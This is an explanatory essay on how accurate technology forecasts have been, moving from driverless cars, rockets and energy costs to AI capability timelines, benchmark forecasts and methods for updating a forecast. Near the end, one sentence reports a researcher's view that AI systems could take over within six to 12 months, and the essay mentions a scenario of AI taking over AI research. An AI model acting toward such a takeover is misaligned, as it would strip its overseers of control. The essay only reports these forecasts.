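Training takes about six years after medical school. A hospital that followed Hinton's advice and stopped admitting trainees in 2016 would therefore have had no new specialists of its own from about 2022, and would have had to compete to hire specialists trained elsewhere.

### Falcon 9 and Starship

SpaceX's main rocket, Falcon 9, had flown 46 times in eight years when Brooks published his predictions in January 2018. By January 2026 it had flown 582 times and was launching more than three times a week. The total grew by almost 40 percent a year, a pace Brooks calls very high for any complex technology. He admits that he did not foresee this growth, but he had made no dated forecast of Falcon 9 launches, so the size of his error can't be measured.

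One reason is that SpaceX created much of the demand itself. About half of the launches since 2018 carried its own satellites, mostly for its Starlink internet service. A forecaster who counted only demand from outside customers would have missed those flights.

Brooks was instead too optimistic about SpaceX's next rocket, now called Starship. The company said in 2017 that it would land cargo on Mars by 2022. Brooks added four years and predicted no earlier than 2026, and he now says he still accepted too much of the hype. He also predicted that people would land on Mars no earlier than 2032 and that there would be a permanent colony no earlier than 2036. In January 2026 he doubted that anyone would land before 2040 or settle there before 2050. He will probably be able to mark his forecasts as correct because he wrote "no earlier than", but he calls them "wildly optimistic."

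By the end of 2025, Starship had made eleven test flights, six of which met their goals, but none had aimed to reach orbit. For a Moon landing, SpaceX would have to refuel the lander in orbit with more than a dozen other flights. Cargo ships had refueled space stations for decades, but nobody had yet transferred extremely cold propellants like Starship's from one spacecraft to another.

In forecasts made on the same day, the forecaster was too pessimistic about SpaceX's Falcon 9 and too optimistic about its Starship. Both errors fit his 2018 distinction between existing products and prototypes. In 2018 Falcon 9 was in regular service and had just begun to land its boosters reliably, while Starship was a design.

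### What larger samples show

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored old forecasts from government, industry and universities. They counted a forecast as correct if the event came early or late by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's time horizon. For example, a forecast made in 2010 for 2020 was correct if the event happened between 2017 and 2023. By this rule, Mark Fields was right in January 2015 when he expected some company to introduce a driverless car within five years. Waymo opened in Phoenix nine months after that deadline, within the eighteen-month margin. Musk's two-year forecast that December was wrong, even with its margin of about seven months.

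Other researchers used different rules, which explains much of the difference in their results.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years ahead | Event within 30% of the time horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years ahead or more | Same | 14% |
| Albright | 100 innovations that a 1967 book expected by 2000 | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50%; about 80% for computers and communications |
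| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | Technology proven in tests, on sale or in experimental use, with partial credit | 76% |

The third row describes Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The high figure in the last row comes from Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), in which ten senior Army scientists graded forecasts from five 1990s publications, one of them a war novel.

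Long-range forecasts look more than five times as accurate in Kott and Perconti's study as in Fye and colleagues', but the two studies measured accuracy differently. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if the technology existed anywhere by 2020, even if it had appeared in 1999 or no army used it. They deliberately left out deployment because armies often buy a weapon only when they need it. A 1990s forecast of driverless taxis by 2020 would pass their test, although almost nobody could ride in one by then. They also removed the forecasters' caveats and had no way to penalize forecasters for technologies they failed to predict.

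In Kott and Perconti's sample, forecasts about sensing, communications and other information technologies averaged 87 percent accuracy, while forecasts about vehicles, weapons and armor averaged 65 percent. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and it matches what Albright found for computers. Albright attributes this to the falling cost and rising power of computers, which were already visible in 1967, so forecasters could extend a trend.

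Fye and colleagues also compared forecasting methods. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend were the most accurate about dates, while expert forecasts had the highest share of events that eventually happened. The engineers who expected driverless taxis fit this pattern, since they were right that the taxis would arrive but wrong about the year.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders graded 27 of 31 predictions in the driverless-car archive as overoptimistic. Collections of famous predictions include too many bold early dates, so forecasts in general may be less overoptimistic than the driverless-car record suggests. However, researchers can measure the size of an error only once the event has happened, and a sample that leaves out technologies that never arrived will miss some of the most overoptimistic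 forecasts.

A larger study for the US Department of Defense extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Of these, 2,092 were specific enough to check, but the analysts could verify only 1,055. Forecasts from six of the eight methods did better than random guesses. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, finds that comparison unconvincing because it is hard to say what a random guess about a technology would be. He also notes that old forecasts rarely came with probabilities, so nobody can check the calibration of most of them.

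The choice of forecasters matters as much as the scoring rule. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, had researchers score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, instead assessed the well-known futurists listed on Wikipedia and found that most had usually been wrong.

Cost forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of dates because costs can be observed every year. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) compares forecasts made in various past years for six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts, and others came from models that extrapolated past costs, either over time or, following Wright's law, with cumulative production. The models' central estimates were closer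 to the observed costs, and their ranges contained those costs much more often than the experts' ranges, which tended to be too narrow. But both methods underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues attribute this to policies and market forces that changed the whole energy sector.

Trend models need data, and new technologies have little. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out that experts are often the only source of information on an emerging technology. Where data exist, a simple trend can do well. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy and colleagues, 2013) used costs from 1977 to 2009 to project that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12. Large solar plants did average about 6 cents that year. Home systems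 cost more, so the central forecast was somewhat too low for them, a rare case of a solar forecast being too optimistic.

### Which features go with which error

A technology's stage when forecasters named their dates separates the cases fairly well.

| Technology and year of forecast | Stage at the time | Other features | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, 2009 | On sale | Modular; governments subsidized buyers | Too late |
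| Falcon 9 launches, 2018 | In regular service | Reusable boosters | Too late |
| Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 | Early trials | Safety-critical; governments paid in advance | Too late |
| Machine translation, 1954 | Demonstration | Public money for research | Too early |
| Driverless cars, 2015 | Test cars | Safety-critical | Too early |
| AI in radiology, 2016 | Research | Safety-critical | Too early |
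| Cargo on Mars, 2018 | Design | New infrastructure in space | Too early |

These are a few hand-picked cases, and it is easy to find a feature that fits them when you already know the outcomes. Even with a thousand forecasts, the analysts in the Department of Defense study could not build a model that predicted accuracy from features such as a technology's maturity and complexity. The table is therefore best read as a set of hypotheses with plausible mechanisms.

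Technologies whose failures can injure people tend to arrive later than forecasters expect, because a demonstration provides little evidence about rare failures. Safety testing delays a technology most when its makers wait for each step to succeed before paying for the next. Covid-19 vaccines were an exception to this pattern of late arrival. They still went through trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, but companies overlapped the trial phases and began manufacturing before they had results.

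Technologies that need new infrastructure also tend to arrive later than forecast, because someone has to build the infrastructure before there are customers to pay for it. Starship needs refueling in orbit. Electric cars need chargers, and forecasters in 2018 expected them to spread sooner than they did, even though dealers were already selling them. Driverless cars avoided this problem because companies designed them for existing roads.

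Public money had the largest effect when it paid for finished products. Subsidies for solar power and advance orders for vaccines gave manufacturers a reason to build factories. Research grants alone did not have this effect for machine translation. Even large purchases do not guarantee speed. In 2019 the US government planned to land astronauts on the Moon in 2024, but by mid-2026 the mission planned for 2027 was only a docking test in Earth orbit. Brooks observes that outside events usually delay new technologies but a war can speed them up. He cites the German V-2 as a rocket that flew more often than Falcon 9. Germany fired 3,172 of them in eight months of the Second World War. Forecasters who relied on peacetime vaccine history in 2020 did not account for the pandemic speeding up vaccine development in a similar way.

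Modular manufacture, in which factories make many small identical units, has the best evidence behind it. Each unit adds to cumulative production, so costs fall quickly, and a buyer can start with one. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* finds that small energy technologies can spread faster than large plants but that their growth is harder to project. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a way to apply this to technologies too new to have a price history. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customized, and researchers then look up how quickly similar technologies became cheaper. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the method gave cost ranges that overlapped 83 to 100 percent with the actual costs. Experts did poorly when asked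 for the costs directly.

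## What carries over to forecasts of AI capability

Many people treat the missed dates for driverless cars as a warning about AI in general. They argue that because demonstrations of the cars misled viewers and the last steps toward reliability took the longest, AI that can do most human work must also be further away than it looks. The history of driverless cars supports both premises, but the conclusion depends on how much other work resembles driving. By late 2026, enough forecasts about AI had reached their target dates to test that conclusion.

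### The argument from driving

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2025 interview that a friend had taken him around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. Eleven years later he still did not consider it finished, because people needed driver's licenses.

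Karpathy calls the reason a "march of nines." A system that works 90 percent of the time has its first nine, one that works 99 percent of the time has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the last. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there. At that rate, a car that starts at 90 percent and needs 99.999 percent would take seven to ten years to become a product. He expected something similar for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. One mistake in software that stores millions of people's personal data can do enormous harm. He thought really useful agents were about a decade away.

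Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who collected the failed predictions about cars, reached a much stronger conclusion. They put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at 0.4 percent, defining it as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. They list ten things that must all happen, estimate the chance of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities.

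| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and electricity production grow enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI does not itself cause a delay | 90% |
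| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely" multiplies ten probabilities to reach an estimate of 0.4 percent. The paper acknowledges that this method is "almost fated to produce low odds," but says its probabilities allow for the way success at one step makes the next more likely. The result is very sensitive to that allowance. Moving each probability halfway to 100 percent raises it from 0.4 percent to 12 percent.

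Only the first two rows of the table are purely about software. Setting both to 100 percent would raise the estimate to just 1.7 percent, because the other rows concern costs, robots, factories and wars. The estimate is therefore mostly a deployment forecast, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected "stunning advancements" in AI along the way. A breakthrough in mathematics cannot refute it unless better software also makes chips and robots arrive sooner, which they doubted would happen quickly, at least for chips.

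### Work that someone can check

Paul Christiano, who lost his bets on robotaxis in ten cities, argued in 2023 that people were learning too much from the single example of self-driving cars. Most minutes of driving are easy, and the skill lies in not failing in the rare hard moments. Most jobs are different. A programmer can write tests, reread the code and try again, so Christiano saw little reason to expect reliability to hold back software engineering as much as it held back cars. He accepted that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is larger than test scores suggest, and expected this to be true throughout machine learning.

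The arithmetic that made films of driverless cars misleading supports his reply. One clean film out of ten tries proves little about a car, because passengers need every trip to go well. But one success is enough for a program if its user has an easy and reliable way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. A program that solves a problem half the time is almost certain to solve it at least once in ten tries, and one that succeeds only 10 percent of the time has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 tries.

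AI agents do not seem to have gained reliability much faster than self-driving cars. The AI evaluation organization METR measures the longest software task a model can complete half the time, counted in hours of a human expert's work. This length doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to METR's Ajeya Cotra (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If a model is equally likely to fail in each hour of work, each doubling halves its failure rate. Another nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold drop in the failure rate, then takes 3.3 doublings, or about two years. Karpathy's memory of Tesla implies one nine every 20 to 30 months. On these rough figures, agents became useful sooner mainly because their users needed fewer nines.

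Patel also objected that today's models already have some common sense about unfamiliar situations, which the makers of driverless cars had to build up slowly, and that another copy of a program costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed that software is far easier to change and spread than anything physical, but doubted that the models generalize as well as Patel thought.

Karpathy's own habits then changed quickly. According to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, he wrote in December 2025 that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. By March 2026 he was leaving most of his coding to agents, and in May he joined the AI company Anthropic. An expert who supervises agents can catch many of their mistakes, so Karpathy's experience fits Christiano's argument. It is weaker evidence about agents that work unsupervised, where the march of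 nines may still apply.

In 2016, people who worked on driverless cars thought Christiano's odds for the technology were far too high. In 2023, he gave transformative AI a 30 percent chance by July 2033, and the researchers he most respected thought that was too low. Insiders may be too optimistic about their own field, but the ones Christiano knew who worked on cars were not.

### What AI researchers expected

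The longest series of expert forecasts comes from a survey of AI researchers that began in 2016. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The table shows the years by which the combined answers gave two milestones a 50 percent chance of being reached.

| Survey | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
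| 2016 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for tasks hardly changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the researchers had all seen the same impressive product, which is when a whole field is most likely to overreact.

However, the answers about occupations suggest that much of the movement is noise. The forecast date for occupations moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. Occupations consist of tasks, so the milestones for tasks and occupations should fall close together, yet the 2023 answers put them 69 years apart. The same people did not answer each time, so the changes are not revisions by individual forecasters. The surveys show that researchers became more optimistic after 2022, but not whether the 13-year shift was too large.

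### Benchmark forecasts

Benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions for AI models, provide better evidence because new scores come in every year. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind of what the best scores on four benchmarks would be in June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
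| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images that an attacker has altered | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Progress was slower than forecast only on the altered images, the one benchmark of the four that directly tests reliability under unusual conditions.

In 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part in FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The next table gives the probabilities they assigned to results that AI had achieved by mid-2025.

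| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results all came from better language models, so they count as little more than one surprise. Someone who gives events a 20 percent chance should expect about one in five to happen. But forecasters kept missing in the same direction, even after seeing the earlier misses.

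Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined FRI's LEAP panel in August 2025. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares his forecasts and the panel's with what happened. He expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. AI had solved 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23 percent for the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average, and AI reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

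According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. He thinks readers would have done well to assume that anything these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Carmakers' targets for 2020 and 2021 needed a much larger correction.

One reason for the misses was that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the scale of benchmark scores. In terms of odds, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. The odds that AI solved a given FrontierMath problem rose from 0.67 to almost 16 in nine months, which looks less abrupt to someone who has watched the odds multiply since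 they were tiny. Repeated misses in one direction, each followed by too small a correction, are more like the errors in solar-power forecasts than those in driverless-car forecasts.

Cotra made the same kind of error within weeks. On January 14, 2026, she forecast that the best model at the end of the year would complete 24-hour tasks half the time, with an 80 percent chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours. The figure for the best model at the time was about five hours. By early March METR had measured a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. The measurement was very imprecise, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take it literally. But if 12 hours was right, even a return to the earlier, slower pace of growth would have brought the figure to about 35 hours by December.

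### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind until around 2054. In 2025, the LEAP panel's median forecast was a chance of about 20 percent that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. If the chance was the same every year, both forecasts imply a probability of only 4 or 5 percent by November 2026. Todd's own forecast was 7 percent by the end of 2027.

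On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with its model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes the hypothesis as the "most classical and compelling" of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict such a result, in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic, called his forecast "pure fantasy."

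The Riemann proof is an extreme case of work that someone can check. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. An author who got 999,999 of every million lines right would still make about 17 mistakes in the proof, and would have a one in 24 million chance of making none. By the march of nines, such a proof should have been extremely unlikely. But the author did not need to write every line correctly the first time, because Lean's checker rejects faulty steps and the author can replace them.

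The prize will come much later, if it comes. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), a solution has to appear in a refereed journal or similar publication, then survive at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance. A proof published in 2027 could not win before 2029. The only problem the institute has recognized as solved, the Poincaré conjecture, took more than seven years from the posting of the proof to the award. The same delay would put a prize for the Riemann hypothesis in early 2034.

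The LEAP forecast's score therefore depends on the question's terms, as with the 2017 question about Waymo. If the proof alone resolves the question as yes, a forecast of 20 percent has a Brier score of 0.64. If the question requires an award by 2030 and none comes in time, the same forecast scores 0.04. Forecasters would then get the better score because journals and committees are slow, even though few of them had expected a proof so soon.

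### After GPT-5

Expectations for AI have also swung back and forth. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many people who had expected a leap. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, pushed back the expected date for full automation of AI research. The researcher had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible, but it did not happen, and full automation before 2028 now seemed to require a breakthrough large enough to break the trend.

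This reasoning is sound, because each ordinary year is evidence against fast progress. But the Redwood post also says that a steady trend in METR's measurements might make automation by 2033 more likely.

People who concluded from GPT-5's release in August 2025 that AI progress had stalled were overreacting, because the model by itself was weak evidence of a slowdown. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes. OpenAI's previous best model, o3, had managed about an hour and a half in April. If the length doubled every seven months, GPT-5 should have reached about 2.2 hours, and if it doubled every four months, about 2.9. METR's range for GPT-5 ran from about one hour to four and a half, so the result was only about 1.2 times as likely under the seven-month trend as under the four-month one. That would raise an undecided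 forecaster's probability for the seven-month trend from 50 percent to about 55.

Progress then sped up. By early 2026 the best model had gone from about two hours to about five, and then perhaps to 12. A reader commenting on the April 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group, noticed that one participant who had become more pessimistic after GPT-5 now seemed to expect automation sooner than they had at the start of 2025 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)).

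### From "AI 2027" to November 2026

The best-documented swing in forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Many readers took the title as the expected date. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ greatly. With a constant hazard rate, for example, the most likely year is always the next one, however distant the median.

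The table tracks the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project and has usually been its most bullish member. The first row comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and the next two come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI research rapidly speeds itself up | Median 2028, after 2027 the year before |
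| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |

An Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The Automated Coder should come first, so a median of late 2029 was well over a year later than the forecast made in April 2025.

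These dates moved later, then earlier, then much earlier, but so far they have not moved more than a careful forecaster's dates might. If the milestones are a year or so apart, the squared changes since April 2025 add up to roughly 12. A forecaster whose initial standard deviation was four years should expect a total of 16 by the time the question resolves. The April 2026 revision came after the winter's jump in measured task lengths, so it was a response to real news.

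Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made a small update in August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which mostly improved their method. They had been extrapolating METR's task lengths, and they pointed out that nobody knows which length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any does.

The sharp change came on November 10, five days after METR published an assessment of Anthropic. METR had spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026). It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the extra speed. Eighty percent of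 0.9 is about 0.7, which would mean AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speed-up had been unlikely under their model. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was below 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version. In the update, all of them thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

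A forecaster who gave the speed-up a 4 percent chance should have raised that to 50 percent after the METR report only if the report was 24 times as likely with a real speed-up as without one. The finding that progress had accelerated may be evidence that strong, given METR's access. METR's estimate of the share due to AI is weaker evidence, because METR called it a guess and stressed its uncertainty. METR also concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but the public report omits the supporting evidence.

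Besides using the report, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several other trends, including how much faster Anthropic's staff say AI makes them and how many research tasks the company has automated. Those extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and their main model gave a median of February 2027 when they used the 1.7 as an input. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because much of the data describes the same company over the same year and some of it is employees' impressions of their own speed.

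Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the change was in the right direction but worries that "some are overreacting." He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also argues that many people were correcting an earlier failure, because the companies had been describing their faster pace for months before METR confirmed it. The same forecaster can make both errors, ignoring a run of small reports and then moving too far on a vivid one. Christiano has also changed his view a lot, and by Mowshowitz's account he now thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

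### Use at work

Since 2021, forecasts of AI capability have mostly predicted progress too late, while famous forecasts of driverless cars predicted their arrival too early. But AI has spread at work faster than forecasters expected, so deployment forecasts do not always err early. Most LEAP participants expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. But experts on the same panel forecast a share for robotaxis in 2027 that now looks several times too high.

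The difference probably comes from what each technology needs to spread. A new model reaches its users through a website on the day of its release, without permits or depots, and an office worker can throw away a bad answer. Capability forecasts have not always been too pessimistic. Léon Dostert's 1954 forecast for machine translation was far too optimistic. The recent forecasters who were too pessimistic had years of data showing progress and expected it to slow.

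AI's effects on the wider economy have grown more slowly than its test scores. Microsoft estimated that 18.8 percent of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 73.3 percent in the United Arab Emirates and averaged 16.2 percent in poorer countries. In an earlier comparison of events with *AI 2027*, quoted on the blog Second Thoughts, overall progress ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, but AI's boost to developers' productivity was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026.

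Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He takes seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself, though, and allows that this could overturn his broader view of AI as a "normal technology". The AI Futures Project expects such self-improvement. The researcher Ege Erdil takes a position between Narayanan and the AI Futures Project. In a conversation with Kokotajlo, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

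## How to update a forecast on news of a demonstration or a delay

A forecaster can prepare most of an update before any news arrives by defining what would count as the event, estimating a date for each of its stages, starting from similar past cases, and writing down how strong the evidence from a particular piece of news would be. When the news comes, the forecaster changes the forecast by as much as the evidence justifies, then imagines that the new forecast turned out to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Tournament data support some of these steps well, but the evidence for others comes from a few cases.

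### Fix the event, then date it three times

In fall 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. That September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the goal. The report defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. A forecaster who had pictured an intern working alone would say OpenAI missed its goal, and only wording fixed in advance can settle the disagreement.

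The exact wording of a question can also justify a very confident forecast. FRI asked Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who predicted the spread of robotaxis, when AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem. He gave 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040, but only 2 percent for 2027, because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits two years after publication before awarding the prize. His 2 percent still looks right despite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

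A forecaster should give separate dates for the first demonstration, the first dependable service and wide use. Driverless cars are going through these stages in that order, but some technologies don't. By October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher had agent usage worth $2,400 a day at list prices, but the agents still failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks when working without help. Wide use inside the company came before dependability because researchers can check and repair the work. News should mainly change the date of the stage it concerns, so a film of a successful run should mainly change the date of the first demonstration, and a fall in price the date of wide use.

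### Start from similar past cases

People tend to believe that their own project will go to plan even when they know that most similar projects ran late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. Roger Buehler and two colleagues (1994) give the Channel Tunnel as an example. Its builders predicted trains between London and Paris by June 1993 at a cost of £4.9 billion. By the time the psychologists wrote, the opening had moved to May 1994 and the expected cost had at least doubled. The psychologists also asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55, longer than even their average worst-case estimate of 49 days.

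The remedy is to start from the outcomes of similar past cases, known as a reference class. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), by the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, illustrates this with a story of Kahneman's. In the 1970s Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a new high-school curriculum. The members estimated that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, who had just given an estimate in that range, how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later.

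Flyvbjerg's method has three steps: choose the class, find the distribution of its outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) describes the effect in statistical terms. The best guess moves toward the average of the class, and the range around it widens to match the spread of the class. A simple formula for the first part is:

adjusted estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

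Here r measures how well such estimates have predicted outcomes in the past, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Kahneman's team expected to finish in about two years, and the teams that had finished took about eight and a half on average. If r is 0.2, the adjusted estimate is 8.5 + 0.2 × (2 − 8.5), or 7.2 years, and there is also a 40 percent chance of never finishing.

The choice of reference class matters a great deal. A carmaker that promised a driverless car in 2016 belonged in a class with other firms that had only test cars, most of which missed their dates. For Waymo's next city, the right comparison is Waymo's earlier cities.

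*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) argues that forecasts based on a reference class are usually more accurate than forecasts based on a project's own details, but concedes that they can miss outcomes with no precedent. The Millennium Prize problems show how far off such forecasts can be. Mayland estimated that the seven problems had been open for about 100 years on average and that mathematicians had solved one. At that rate of one solution in 700 problem-years, the chance of solving any of the remaining six within five years would be about 4 percent. The class contained only problems that people had tackled without capable AI. Mayland gave it little weight, partly because the head of Google DeepMind had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one.

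### Write down what the news would prove

Before reading about a demonstration or a delay, the forecaster should write down how probable such news is if the technology is near and how probable it is if the technology is far away. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. People tend to skip the second, because it takes some thought to see that a company years from finishing would probably release an impressive video too.

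Writing the numbers down early also exposes forecasts that contradict themselves. Suppose someone gives a technology a 50 percent chance of arriving by a certain date, thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a successful demonstration this year, and expects to be at 70 percent after seeing it. These numbers can't all be right, because the later forecasts have to average 50 and 0.8 × 70 is already 56, even if the forecast would fall to zero without a demonstration. In general:

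forecast after the news ≤ forecast before the news / probability of the news

If a forecaster gave deployment a 50 percent chance and a successful demonstration an 80 percent chance, the demonstration can raise the deployment forecast to at most 50/0.8, or 62.5 percent. News that the forecaster fully expected can barely move the forecast, however impressive the demonstration looks.

### How far to move

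The best evidence on the size of revisions comes from the same series of geopolitical tournaments that produced the first superforecasters. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020, *Small steps to accuracy*) studied 515 people who forecast on 481 questions between 2011 and 2015. The average participant made two forecasts per question and moved the probability by 20 percentage points with each revision. Atanasov and colleagues split the participants at the median for how often they revised and for how much, then scored each group on different questions from those used for the split. Their Brier scale runs from 0 to 2, so the table halves their scores to match the scale used earlier.

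| Revisions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.146 |
| Large and frequent | 0.187 |
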